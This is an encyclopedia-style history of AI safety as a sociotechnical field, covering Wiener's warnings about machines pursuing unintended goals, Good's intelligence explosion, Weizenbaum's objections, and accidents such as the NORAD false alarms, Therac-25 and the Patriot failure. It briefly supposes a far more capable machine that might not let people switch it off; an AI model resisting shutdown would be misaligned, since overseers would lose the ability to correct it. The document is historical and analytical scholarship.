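# The History of AI Safety as a Sociotechnical Field

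## What does it mean to call AI safety a sociotechnical field?

AI safety is the research field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its members work in universities, government institutes, non-profit organisations and companies that build AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They test what AI models can do, look for ways to make models behave as people intend, and advise governments on rules. Many of the field's founders cared most about harm on the scale of human extinction. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) offer one explanation in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, arguing that researchers in each socially minded branch of AI fear the dangers they learned to fear through their branch's history.

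### The terms

"AI safety" has a broad and a narrow sense, which the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call the Safety Conception and the Catastrophic Conception. In the broad sense, the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, such as a study of why hospital software that ranks arriving patients by urgency underrates the needs of one ethnic group. In the narrow sense, the field deals with catastrophic harm from future systems. This excludes the hospital study but includes research on whether a machine far more capable than people would let them switch it off. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that researchers often endorse the broad view but follow the narrow one in their work. They argue for the broad view, partly because the boundary of a field affects whose research gets priority and whose advice governments hear. Andrus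 and colleagues use the narrow sense, and the meaning of "safety" has shifted more than once since they wrote.

A sociotechnical system consists of machines, people and institutions that behave together in ways none of the parts explains alone. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London coined the term from their work with English coal miners in the 1940s and 1950s. The triage program is part of such a system because a nurse may overrule its ranking, a manager decides how many beds are ready, and a regulator may forbid its use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI system" broadly enough to include the choice of what to measure, the purchase of the software and the incentives of the staff. It cites a similar real case, in which a program in the United States that allocated extra care to high-risk patients used each patient's past health-care costs to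 estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed it. Testing the code against its specification would not have revealed the fault, because the specification itself equated cost with need.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on system safety, the engineering discipline that treats accidents as failures of control over a whole system. On this view, safety is a property of software, operators and organisations taken together, so a reliable model may still be part of an unsafe system. Hardly anyone now disputes this in principle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 contributors, also accepts that risks come from a model's interactions with people,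 organisations and institutions as well as from the model itself. Dobbe complained that the mitigations in the previous year's edition were nearly all technical.

A normative social order is the set of laws, roles, duties and expectations that people place a machine within and use to judge its behaviour. Doctors, courts and patients judge a hospital's triage program by medical duty, law and custom as well as by its accuracy. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives a stricter definition: a scheme that classifies every action as punishable or not, and a scheme of enforcement that penalises the punishable ones. The penalty can be as mild as a frown. Written rules settle only part of the classification. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018)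 points out that even whether a driver broke a numerical speed limit can depend on visibility and on whether children were nearby.

Köster and colleagues tested how such an order develops among simulated agents that learn by trial and error. The agents gathered berries worth four points each. One kind was poisonous, and a hundred time steps after an agent ate it, every later berry was worth only one point to that agent. The delay made the cause hard to learn. In some runs the researchers made the poisonous berry taboo: eating it changed the agent's colour, and others earned points by punishing a marked agent. Agents did better with the taboo. In the middle stages of learning, they did better still with a second taboo on a harmless berry, because the extra rule gave them more practice at punishing and complying. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so the experiment is evidence about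 how enforcement spreads, not about where rules come from. But it suggests that an engineer who looked only for the useful rules in a hospital would misunderstand how the hospital maintains order.

Current language models seem to be bad at working out a group's unstated rules. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer model into a group of models that debated exam questions and replied "No response" whenever a model broke an unstated rule. One kind of rule required an invented word in place of a common one, such as "brimble" for "because." Remembering the last ten debates was not enough for the newcomer to learn the rules, even when it was a much stronger model. Adding components for inferring rules helped, but the models then also copied quirks of the group that were irrelevant to the enforced rule.

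Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers, its users or humanity intend. This definition leaves open whose goals count, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A triage program that keeps queues short may be aligned with the hospital's managers but not with the patients it sends home too early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) adds that current work tends to focus more on a system's behaviour than on its goals or values.

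An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. If every triage program in a country failed on the same day, the deaths would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote some prominent researchers who define the whole problem of AI safety as a threat to human survival or a permanent loss of human power.

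### The thesis of 2021

People who call AI safety "sociotechnical" usually mean it studies systems that include people. Andrus and colleagues also mean that society shaped the field itself, and that its methods reflect its origins. They made this historical argument to support a proposal for training computer science graduate students. They compare AI safety with fair machine learning, the study of bias in programs that learn from data, and with "human-in-the-loop autonomy", their own label for research on robots and control systems that work with people. The characteristic fear is extinction in AI safety, inequity in fair machine learning, and accidents in human-in-the-loop autonomy.

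The tools of AI safety, in their account, are forecasting and value alignment. Forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach given abilities, often by asking experts. Value alignment researchers try to make a program's objective match what the relevant people want. In one method, inverse reinforcement learning, engineers have the system observe what people do and infer the goal that best explains it, instead of writing down a goal themselves. A triage program built this way would analyze thousands of doctors' decisions and estimate what the doctors were trying to achieve.

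Researchers in fair machine learning use fairness criteria and methods of accountability. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment, and group fairness compares rates of acceptance or error between groups. Some criteria conflict. For example, suppose a triage program assesses 100 patients in each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B need urgent care. In both groups the program catches 80 per cent of the urgent cases, and 80 per cent of the patients it flags are urgent. It flags 50 patients in group A, 10 of them wrongly, so its false-alarm rate among the 50 non-urgent patients is 20 per cent. It flags 20 in group B, 4 of them wrongly, so the rate among the 80 non-urgent patients is 5 per cent. No program that makes mistakes can equalise all three rates when the groups differ in need, so someone has to decide which inequality matters most. Accountability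 concerns what happens after the program is used, such as whether a patient can get an explanation and contest the ranking.

Human-in-the-loop researchers borrow controllability and reachability from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. A system is controllable if an operator's commands can bring it to the state the operator wants. Reachability concerns the states a system could get into. A self-driving car meets the reachability condition for safety if none of the states it could get into over the next few seconds counts as a crash. Andrus and colleagues describe a lane change in which the car follows an assertive plan, based on what other drivers will probably do, and falls back on the reachability condition when a driver does something outside the expected range.

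They then argue that the three fears "stem from alternative histories of the sorts of dangers faced" when people bring technical systems into a normative social order. Because the tools follow from the fears, a researcher who adopts a fairness criterion or an alignment method has already accepted a view of what can go wrong and for whom. The mathematics therefore cannot serve as a neutral check on that view. The paper also lists "abstraction traps", ways that a technical model leaves out the society around it.

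### The companion paper

Four of the same five researchers extended the comparison in a second paper, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021). It compares the fields on four points: what each counts as valuable, how its models relate to the outside world, how its members reach agreement, and what they do about failure.

| Axis | AI safety | Fair machine learning | Human-in-the-loop autonomy |
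|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Epistemic alignment (the system learns human preferences, with its uncertainty about them) | Distributive guarantees | Precise control |
| Optimization | Mechanism design (the designer picks an outcome, then sets incentives that produce it) | Classification | Reachability |
| Consensus | Forecasting | Debate | Certification |
| Failure | Provable benefit | Contestability | Stability (the system settles back to a desired state) |

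Dean and colleagues illustrate the differences between the fields with a road used by self-driving cars. An AI safety researcher would model the entire roadway and create incentives for every road user to conform to the model. A control engineer would start from the laws of motion and safe following distances and calculate which crashes are possible. Researchers in fair machine learning might care less about reducing crashes than about recording where they happen and who is responsible. The fields also differ in whom they listen to. AI safety forecasters defer to eminent computer scientists. People in fair machine learning want the people a technology harms to join the discussion, while aerospace engineers rely on regulators, whose specifications seldom need further debate once they exist.

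The fields differ most in how they handle failure. AI safety researchers of this school hope to design a system that acts in people's interests even in situations its designers never considered, and if that fails, the only remedy left is an off switch. Fair machine learning researchers expect failure, build in ways to contest and revise the system, and sometimes conclude that nobody should deploy the technology at all. Dean and colleagues also apply the scheme to consumer drones. Control engineers work on preventing collisions with people, fairness researchers object to biased recognition and surveillance and may reject the product outright, and AI safety researchers think about swarms whose goals have drifted from human ones.

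The comparison has weaknesses. It rests on a reading of research papers, without interviews or surveys. The third field is partly Gilbert and colleagues' own construction, and they admit that identifying it is more speculative than identifying the other two. The column for AI safety resembles one school in particular, that of the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Gilbert worked. Five years later, the comparison looks dated. Casper and colleagues group the field's priorities under risk assessment, development, control and the resilience of society, and much of the work consists of testing and monitoring existing models. They also limit their subject to general-purpose AI, leaving out self-driving cars, an example the earlier comparison relied on heavily.

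### The gap in the case

Andrus and colleagues have better evidence for two of their histories than for the other. For fair machine learning, they can point to "Machine Bias", an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into racial inequalities in the software that courts used in pretrial detention, and to legal scholars' arguments that such systems could violate anti-discrimination law. For human-in-the-loop autonomy, they point to aerospace, whose engineers verify designs mathematically and duplicate critical parts, and to older research on accidents. They name no particular crash, but the industry's record is public.

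They cite two motives for AI safety. One is the prediction of a "technological singularity", a point after which machine intelligence grows so fast that people can no longer foresee or direct what it does, for which they cite a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The other is a trend, the recent use of machine learning in critical infrastructure. Their abstract traces each field's outlook to "the particular dangers faced by past integration of technical systems", but they name no past system that failed, and human extinction could hardly be a past danger that a field learned from.

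The thesis worth testing is that failures of earlier machines and institutions taught the founders of AI safety what to fear, because it could turn out to be false. Defenders of the thesis might broaden it to include fears inherited from books, but every fear has some history in that sense, so the broader version is nearly empty. Kroll and colleagues give some reason to doubt the stricter one. They accuse writers on AI safety of treating AI as a wholly novel technology and so ignoring what investigators learned from Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. If they are right, the fear of extinction developed among people who thought they had little to learn from past disasters.

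The history that follows, from the late 1940s to 2026, provides evidence for judging whether the thesis holds for AI safety. It holds, much as it does for the other two fields, if the founders based their written arguments on machines that went wrong or on institutions that lost control of dangerous technology. If the founders reasoned mainly from what a more intelligent machine would do, without drawing on any actual failure, the fear of extinction needs a different explanation.

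## Who first warned that machines might pursue the wrong purpose?

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), probably gave the first detailed warning that a machine might efficiently pursue a goal its owners did not really want. Older warnings were mostly about machines surpassing people. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines might come to rule mankind. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing warned that a machine might outthink people, and that our species would feel "greatly humbled" even if it could still cut the power at the right moments (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In another passage from that year, he expected the machines to take control at some stage (reprinted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In neither passage did Turing discuss what the machines would be trying to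 achieve.

During the Second World War Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns automatically. Pilots dodged, so the equipment had to keep correcting its predictions from new observations. Engineers call this feedback, meaning that a system measures the results of its actions and adjusts. Wiener saw feedback in animals too, and in a 1948 book he named the study of control and communication in machines and living things "cybernetics". For some years he was not very worried about computers. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, discusses a 1952 paper in which Wiener held that the machine was far less complex than a living organism, so its dangers were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Programs that learned seem to have changed his mind.

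### Wiener's argument

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science* (Wiener, 1960), started from programs that played games. The simplest kind scored each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and chose the move with the highest score. A learning program also stopped from time to time to review past games, work out which weights went with winning, and adjust its own to match. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play, such a program could clearly beat the man who wrote it at checkers. He concluded that, contrary to popular belief, a machine can produce something that no one has put into it. The designer of a learning machine loses track of many of the steps behind its conclusions, and may not know what its moves are for.

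Wiener then turned to speed, arguing that even if people can eventually understand any machine, they may do so too late, like a driver who sees a wall only when the car is about to hit it. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs.

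Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time must be sure its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated the danger with a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water, and it does exactly what he told it to do, but he cannot stop it. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it.

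The argument depends on all three claims. If designers could foresee everything a machine would do, they could correct a bad goal before starting it. If the machine were slow, they could correct it while it was running. And if a fast, inventive machine had the right goal, it would be no threat by this argument.

Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. He thought armed forces would quite likely use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from experience, since enough nuclear wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning them. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won under the rules but sacrificed everything the country valued, including its survival.

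This machine could work perfectly. The fault would lie in the scoring rules, which a military staff would write, and in the decision to let a score settle a question of national survival. Wiener made the point about institutions more openly in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report. Asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, he said they could if people let them, but would not unless people created a set-up in which they would. He said nobody was an expert in atomic war because nobody had experience of one, and he called the tendency to program war games by artificial criteria "top-level foolishness". He wanted systems that would tell commanders what would follow from pushing the button in many different circumstances, and when not to push it, while leaving the choice to people. He blamed the danger on "gadget worshipers" and on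 officials too lazy or cowardly to make decisions themselves.

Wiener's article gives mixed support to the thesis of Andrus and colleagues. He described real military war-gaming and a real program that outplayed its author, but he cited no accident. The best-known false alarms of nuclear attack came after his article. The one past institution he discussed at length was slavery. Owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and Wiener thought nobody could fully have both. He imagined that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up directing their Roman masters.

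### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. To believe otherwise, he wrote, was to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

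Denying that machines have a will answers Wiener's comparison with slavery, because a slave has interests that may clash with his master's. But it doesn't answer Wiener's bottle factory example, in which the owner is ruined even though the machine has no will.

Wiener and Samuel meant different things by "put in" when they disagreed about whether machines can be original. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, cites Samuel's estimate that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10^40 choices, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per nanosecond. Samuel therefore could not have put the right moves into his program. He put in a procedure for finding good ones, and the program used it to become a better player than he was. The program did only what he had instructed, but he could not have predicted its moves, and that unpredictability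 matters more to anyone who has to rely on a machine.

Wiener's point about speed also holds despite the reply, because a machine can follow its instructions faithfully but too fast for anyone to intervene. The remark about subsidiary intentions supports Wiener, since if a program derives its lesser goals from the one its programmer specified, a mistake in that goal will spread to all of them.

### Good's intelligence explosion

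I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, thought the saying Samuel defended had begun to "wear thin". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to a program that proved theorems in geometry. When asked to show that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, it compared the triangle with its own mirror image, a neater proof than its programmers would have thought of.

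In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Burden et al. (2023) quote this passage, including the condition, in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

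The argument assumes that somebody can build the first machine. Good's reason for thinking so was mostly about cost. In his 1962 essay, he supposed that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then be possible at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a little more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a cheaper and larger design. He guessed the date would be 1978, which was wrong, but the error does not affect the rest of the argument.

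The step from a machine that surpasses "any person" to an intelligence explosion is weaker than it looks. Designing a computer takes many people and a lot of industry, so a machine that beat every individual engineer might not beat the whole profession. Good had a partial answer: the machines could link up and act as one, whereas human committees have to communicate by slow speech. He gave less support to the assumption that improvement keeps going. Each better design has to make the next one possible without a steep rise in cost or difficulty, which Good took for granted when he wrote "unquestionably". In a note to the 1962 essay, he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might become unbalanced, as firms and countries can grow too large. He thought a ceiling was unlikely but did not show that there was none.

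Safety depends entirely on Good's condition that the machine be docile, but he did little to develop it. Under this condition, the machine would explain how people can control it, which helps only if they can already trust its explanation. Wiener's doubt that a slave can be both intelligent and obedient applies directly.

Good was nevertheless an enthusiast. His 1966 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1962 he discussed the danger that rival machines might come into conflict, and proposed either a single machine under the United Nations or an American and a Russian machine that would meet at a summit and decide to merge. He had raised a worse possibility in 1959, when he wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines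 the aim of serving people. Extinction was one possible outcome of his reasoning and did not depend on an accident. The writer Vernor Vinge took up this reasoning in his 1993 essay on the technological singularity.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, started from programs that people were already using. His 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's own words into its replies. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum* (2008), an obituary in MIT's newspaper The Tech, he was shocked that many users took the program seriously and opened their hearts to it.

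Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, cited Wiener's article and applied its concerns to the war in Vietnam. He distinguished programs that rest on a theory from programs that do not. Programming errors aside, a user who disputes an answer from Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, is disputing a known mathematical theory. Weizenbaum considered the systems that selected targets in Vietnam, and the Pentagon's war games, to be huge patchworks that teams of programmers had strung together until they worked, with no underlying theory for a critic to examine. Wiener had imagined a military machine with a bad criterion for victory, but nobody could readily state the criteria of the systems Weizenbaum described.

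Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) makes a more radical claim, which Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes at length. Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may even reach correct ones, but that people ought not to give them such tasks because the computers would reach their answers on grounds that no human being should accept. He would therefore object even if both the purpose and the answer were right, whereas for Wiener the right purpose removes the problem.

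In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, though many readers had taken him to claim that machines would never be clever enough. He argued that computers learn about the world differently from people, so their intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. He also feared what patients would come to think of themselves if a program treated them. He observed that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what is lost in the process.

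Moor, a philosopher, replied that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical matter. People can judge it by its record where standards are clear, as in betting on horses, and by the reasons it gives where standards are fuzzy. His example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its recommendations. In an early evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of them acceptable. Moor added that if a computer ever made better decisions than people, its grounds would probably differ from theirs, so the difference alone would not show whether its decisions were better or worse.

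Moor has the stronger argument where a record exists and a mistake is survivable. His test fails in Wiener's case because no one can build up a record of decisions about nuclear war. It also does not fully answer Weizenbaum's objection about the courts. A defendant may want a judge who can understand and take responsibility for the sentence, and good average results over thousands of defendants do not provide one.

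### Why no field followed

The money went into building computers. In 1972 Weizenbaum observed that government agencies and other very large organisations supported most of the computing that had any use outside the computer industry. In 1976 he repeated his charge that the US Department of Defense, the chief sponsor of speech recognition research, saw the technology as a long step towards a fully automated battlefield. The main sponsor of this research was thus the kind of institution Wiener had most wanted to restrain. Burden et al. name no organisation from before 2000 that was devoted to making advanced AI safe, and they describe most thought on the subject before then as extremely speculative.

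Researchers also had almost nothing to study, because there were no ultraintelligent machines, or even programs capable enough to do damage by pursuing the wrong goal. A checkers program with a bad goal would only lose games. Wiener said in 1964 that machines would not learn more than people for a long time, if ever, and Moor wrote in 1979 that computers had nowhere near the general intelligence of an average person.

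The critics also disagreed about what to do. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built as soon as possible, while Weizenbaum wanted certain programs left unwritten. Wiener's advice to check a machine's purpose came closest to a research problem, but he offered no method, and he died in March 1964, weeks after the interview.

Meanwhile, people in the AI profession wanted to make machines do more. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" but a serious attempt to hand over to machines problems that seemed to need human intelligence. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, told U.S. News & World Report that one could no more stop computers than a river, and that a computer, like a knife, was dangerous only in irresponsible hands. When Weizenbaum's book appeared, John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence,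 attributed its positions to the politics of the "new left". In 1981 Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and thought it ironic that Wiener had died too soon to see that his fears were largely unjustified.

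## What did accidents with earlier computer systems teach?

In May 1981 auditors explained to Congress why American military computers had falsely shown a Soviet nuclear attack three times. These computers were not intelligent and had no goals that could go wrong. Over the next ten years a radiation machine and a missile battery failed with worse results, and investigators reconstructed all three cases in detail. If the founders of AI safety learned what to fear from past dangers, these accidents are an obvious possible source.

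### False alarms of nuclear war

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, operates from a bunker inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and watches for missile attacks. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later. In 1979 NORAD's computers analysed these signals and sent the results to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. A missile from the Soviet Union would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner.

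On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data for a simulated attack had entered the live warning computers by mistake. But NORAD's commander wrote to the head of the Air Force that he could not tell whether a person, a computer or both had caused the false alarm.

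The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union, while the Pentagon's screens showed an attack from submarines. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) attributed these alarms to one faulty integrated circuit. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

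The faulty circuit cost 46 cents. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the repairs had cost over $16 million, most of it for a separate site for testing software. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. Officers at NORAD also had no display of the messages their computers were sending out, so when the Strategic Air Command telephoned to ask about the missiles, they could only reply that they had no sign of any. On 6 June NORAD ran the live system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

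Investigators disagreed about how close the country had come to disaster. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, because officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Some satellite and radar signals reached the posts without passing through NORAD, and these showed no attack. The numbers also changed more erratically than they would in a real attack, and the data showed different attacks at different posts. GAO's witness in 1985 said that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators have the better case for June 1980, but they also asked whether the officers would have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of false data, and did not answer the question.

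One false alarm nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later director of the Central Intelligence Agency, wrote that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits the aide's remark, in another National Security Archive posting, that he had listened in on that night's conference call.

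### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a cancer radiation machine made by the government-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat shallow tissue with electrons or deeper tissue with X-rays. The X-ray mode needed an electron beam about a hundred times stronger, which struck a metal target to produce X-rays that then passed through a cone-shaped filter. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the turntable was in the wrong place when the beam came on, the patient could receive a huge dose. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical locks prevented this. For the Therac-25, AECL left out many of them and relied on software that one programmer wrote over several years.

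*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 from lawsuits and government files. Three patients died from the overdoses or related complications. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, quickly corrected it and turned on the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that the patient had received far too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused. But the patient had already felt a burning shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. He died five months after the accident, and simulations later suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

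The fault depended on the operator's typing speed. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and checked for changes to the prescription only at the start. If an operator changed the mode and finished within the eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to suit the new mode while another kept the beam settings for the old one. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at once. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. After a second fatal overdose at Tyler three weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the steps with the operator until he could trigger it at will, and explained to AECL that the typing had to be fast.

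The last overdose, at Yakima in Washington state, came from a different error. The program used a counter to mark that the turntable still needed checking, and added one to it on every pass. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" on one of those passes, and the patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

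The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25 at Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, because beginners edited the settings in unusual ways. The machine's independent circuits shut the beam off, and nobody was hurt. The error became dangerous in the Therac-25 because AECL had removed these circuits. This comparison is the best evidence that the coding error alone did not cause the deaths.

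AECL's other decisions made the problem worse. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors and, without explanation, put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch. It could not make the switch fail, but it changed the design and told hospitals that its analysis showed at least a 100,000-fold improvement. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that this claim was one reason the staff did not suspect the machine when a patient was burned there that December. They still asked AECL, which replied that an overdose was impossible and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then it knew about the Hamilton patient, and a patient in Georgia had already sued it.

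Regulators identified part of the problem before the Tyler accidents. In November 1985 the Canadian radiation authority asked AECL for an independent device to check the turntable's position, and for software that would stop treatment after a dose error instead of pausing. AECL had made neither change when the accidents happened. It then sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape the switch open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. The FDA and AECL exchanged drafts of a repair plan for more than a year, and an AECL manager later said that changes already planned would have prevented the last overdose at Yakima.

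### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot missile battery defending the area never fired at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the computer's clock.

When the Patriot's radar detected an object, the computer predicted where it would be next from its speed and the time of the last sighting. The radar then processed signals only from a small area around that point, called the range gate. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimal (0.333...). The computer's registers held 24 bits, so it cut off the rest, and the stored value was too small by about 0.0000000954. The battery had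 been running for about 100 hours:

- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second
- 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = about 0.343 seconds
- 0.343 seconds × 1,676 metres per second = about 575 metres

The last line uses GAO's approximate speed for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour. GAO's table gives a shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At either speed, the radar was searching the wrong area, because the system lost its target once the gate had shifted by about 137 metres, half its width.

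The calculation is incomplete, because if the clock were wrong by the same amount at both sightings, the errors would cancel when the computer subtracted one time from the other. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had introduced a more accurate conversion in only some parts of the software. This partial repair made the system worse because the computer was now comparing an accurate time with an inaccurate one.

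There was also an institutional failure, and there was time to prevent it. Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe and to move often, operating for only a few hours in one place. The US Army used it against much faster missiles, from fixed positions, for days at a time. American commanders did not attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and on 11 February the US Army received their data, which showed the range gate shifting by 20 per cent after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach the critical 50 per cent after 20 hours. Nobody in the army made that calculation before the attack, and officials assumed other crews did not run their systems for that long.

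The army released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. On 21 February the army warned crews that "very long run times" could cause a problem, without saying how long. Crews could have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds by turning the system off and on. Unlike AECL, which had denied for months that its machine could be at fault, the army accepted the evidence within days, but it did not give crews an instruction they could follow.

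### The computer scientists organise

Wiener's main worry was that a machine would pursue a purpose its owners did not want, which happened in none of these cases. They are more relevant to his other point, that people may not understand what a machine is doing soon enough to stop it. Leveson and Turner add that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors at all, since most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a condition that nobody thought to include. The Patriot's requirements did not include running for 100 hours. Such omissions are closer to Wiener's main worry, because a program can meet its specification and still do harm.

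Some computer scientists had already begun to organise around this problem. In 1981 a group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, began discussing nuclear war by email. In 1983 it became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a membership organisation that criticised the military's growing dependence on computers. Its first president, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, wrote *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), which began with a false alarm in 1960. An American radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon, and the warning system, whose model of the world left out the moon, reported a missile attack. Smith argued that a mathematical proof can show that a program matches its designers' model of the world, but not that the model matches the world.

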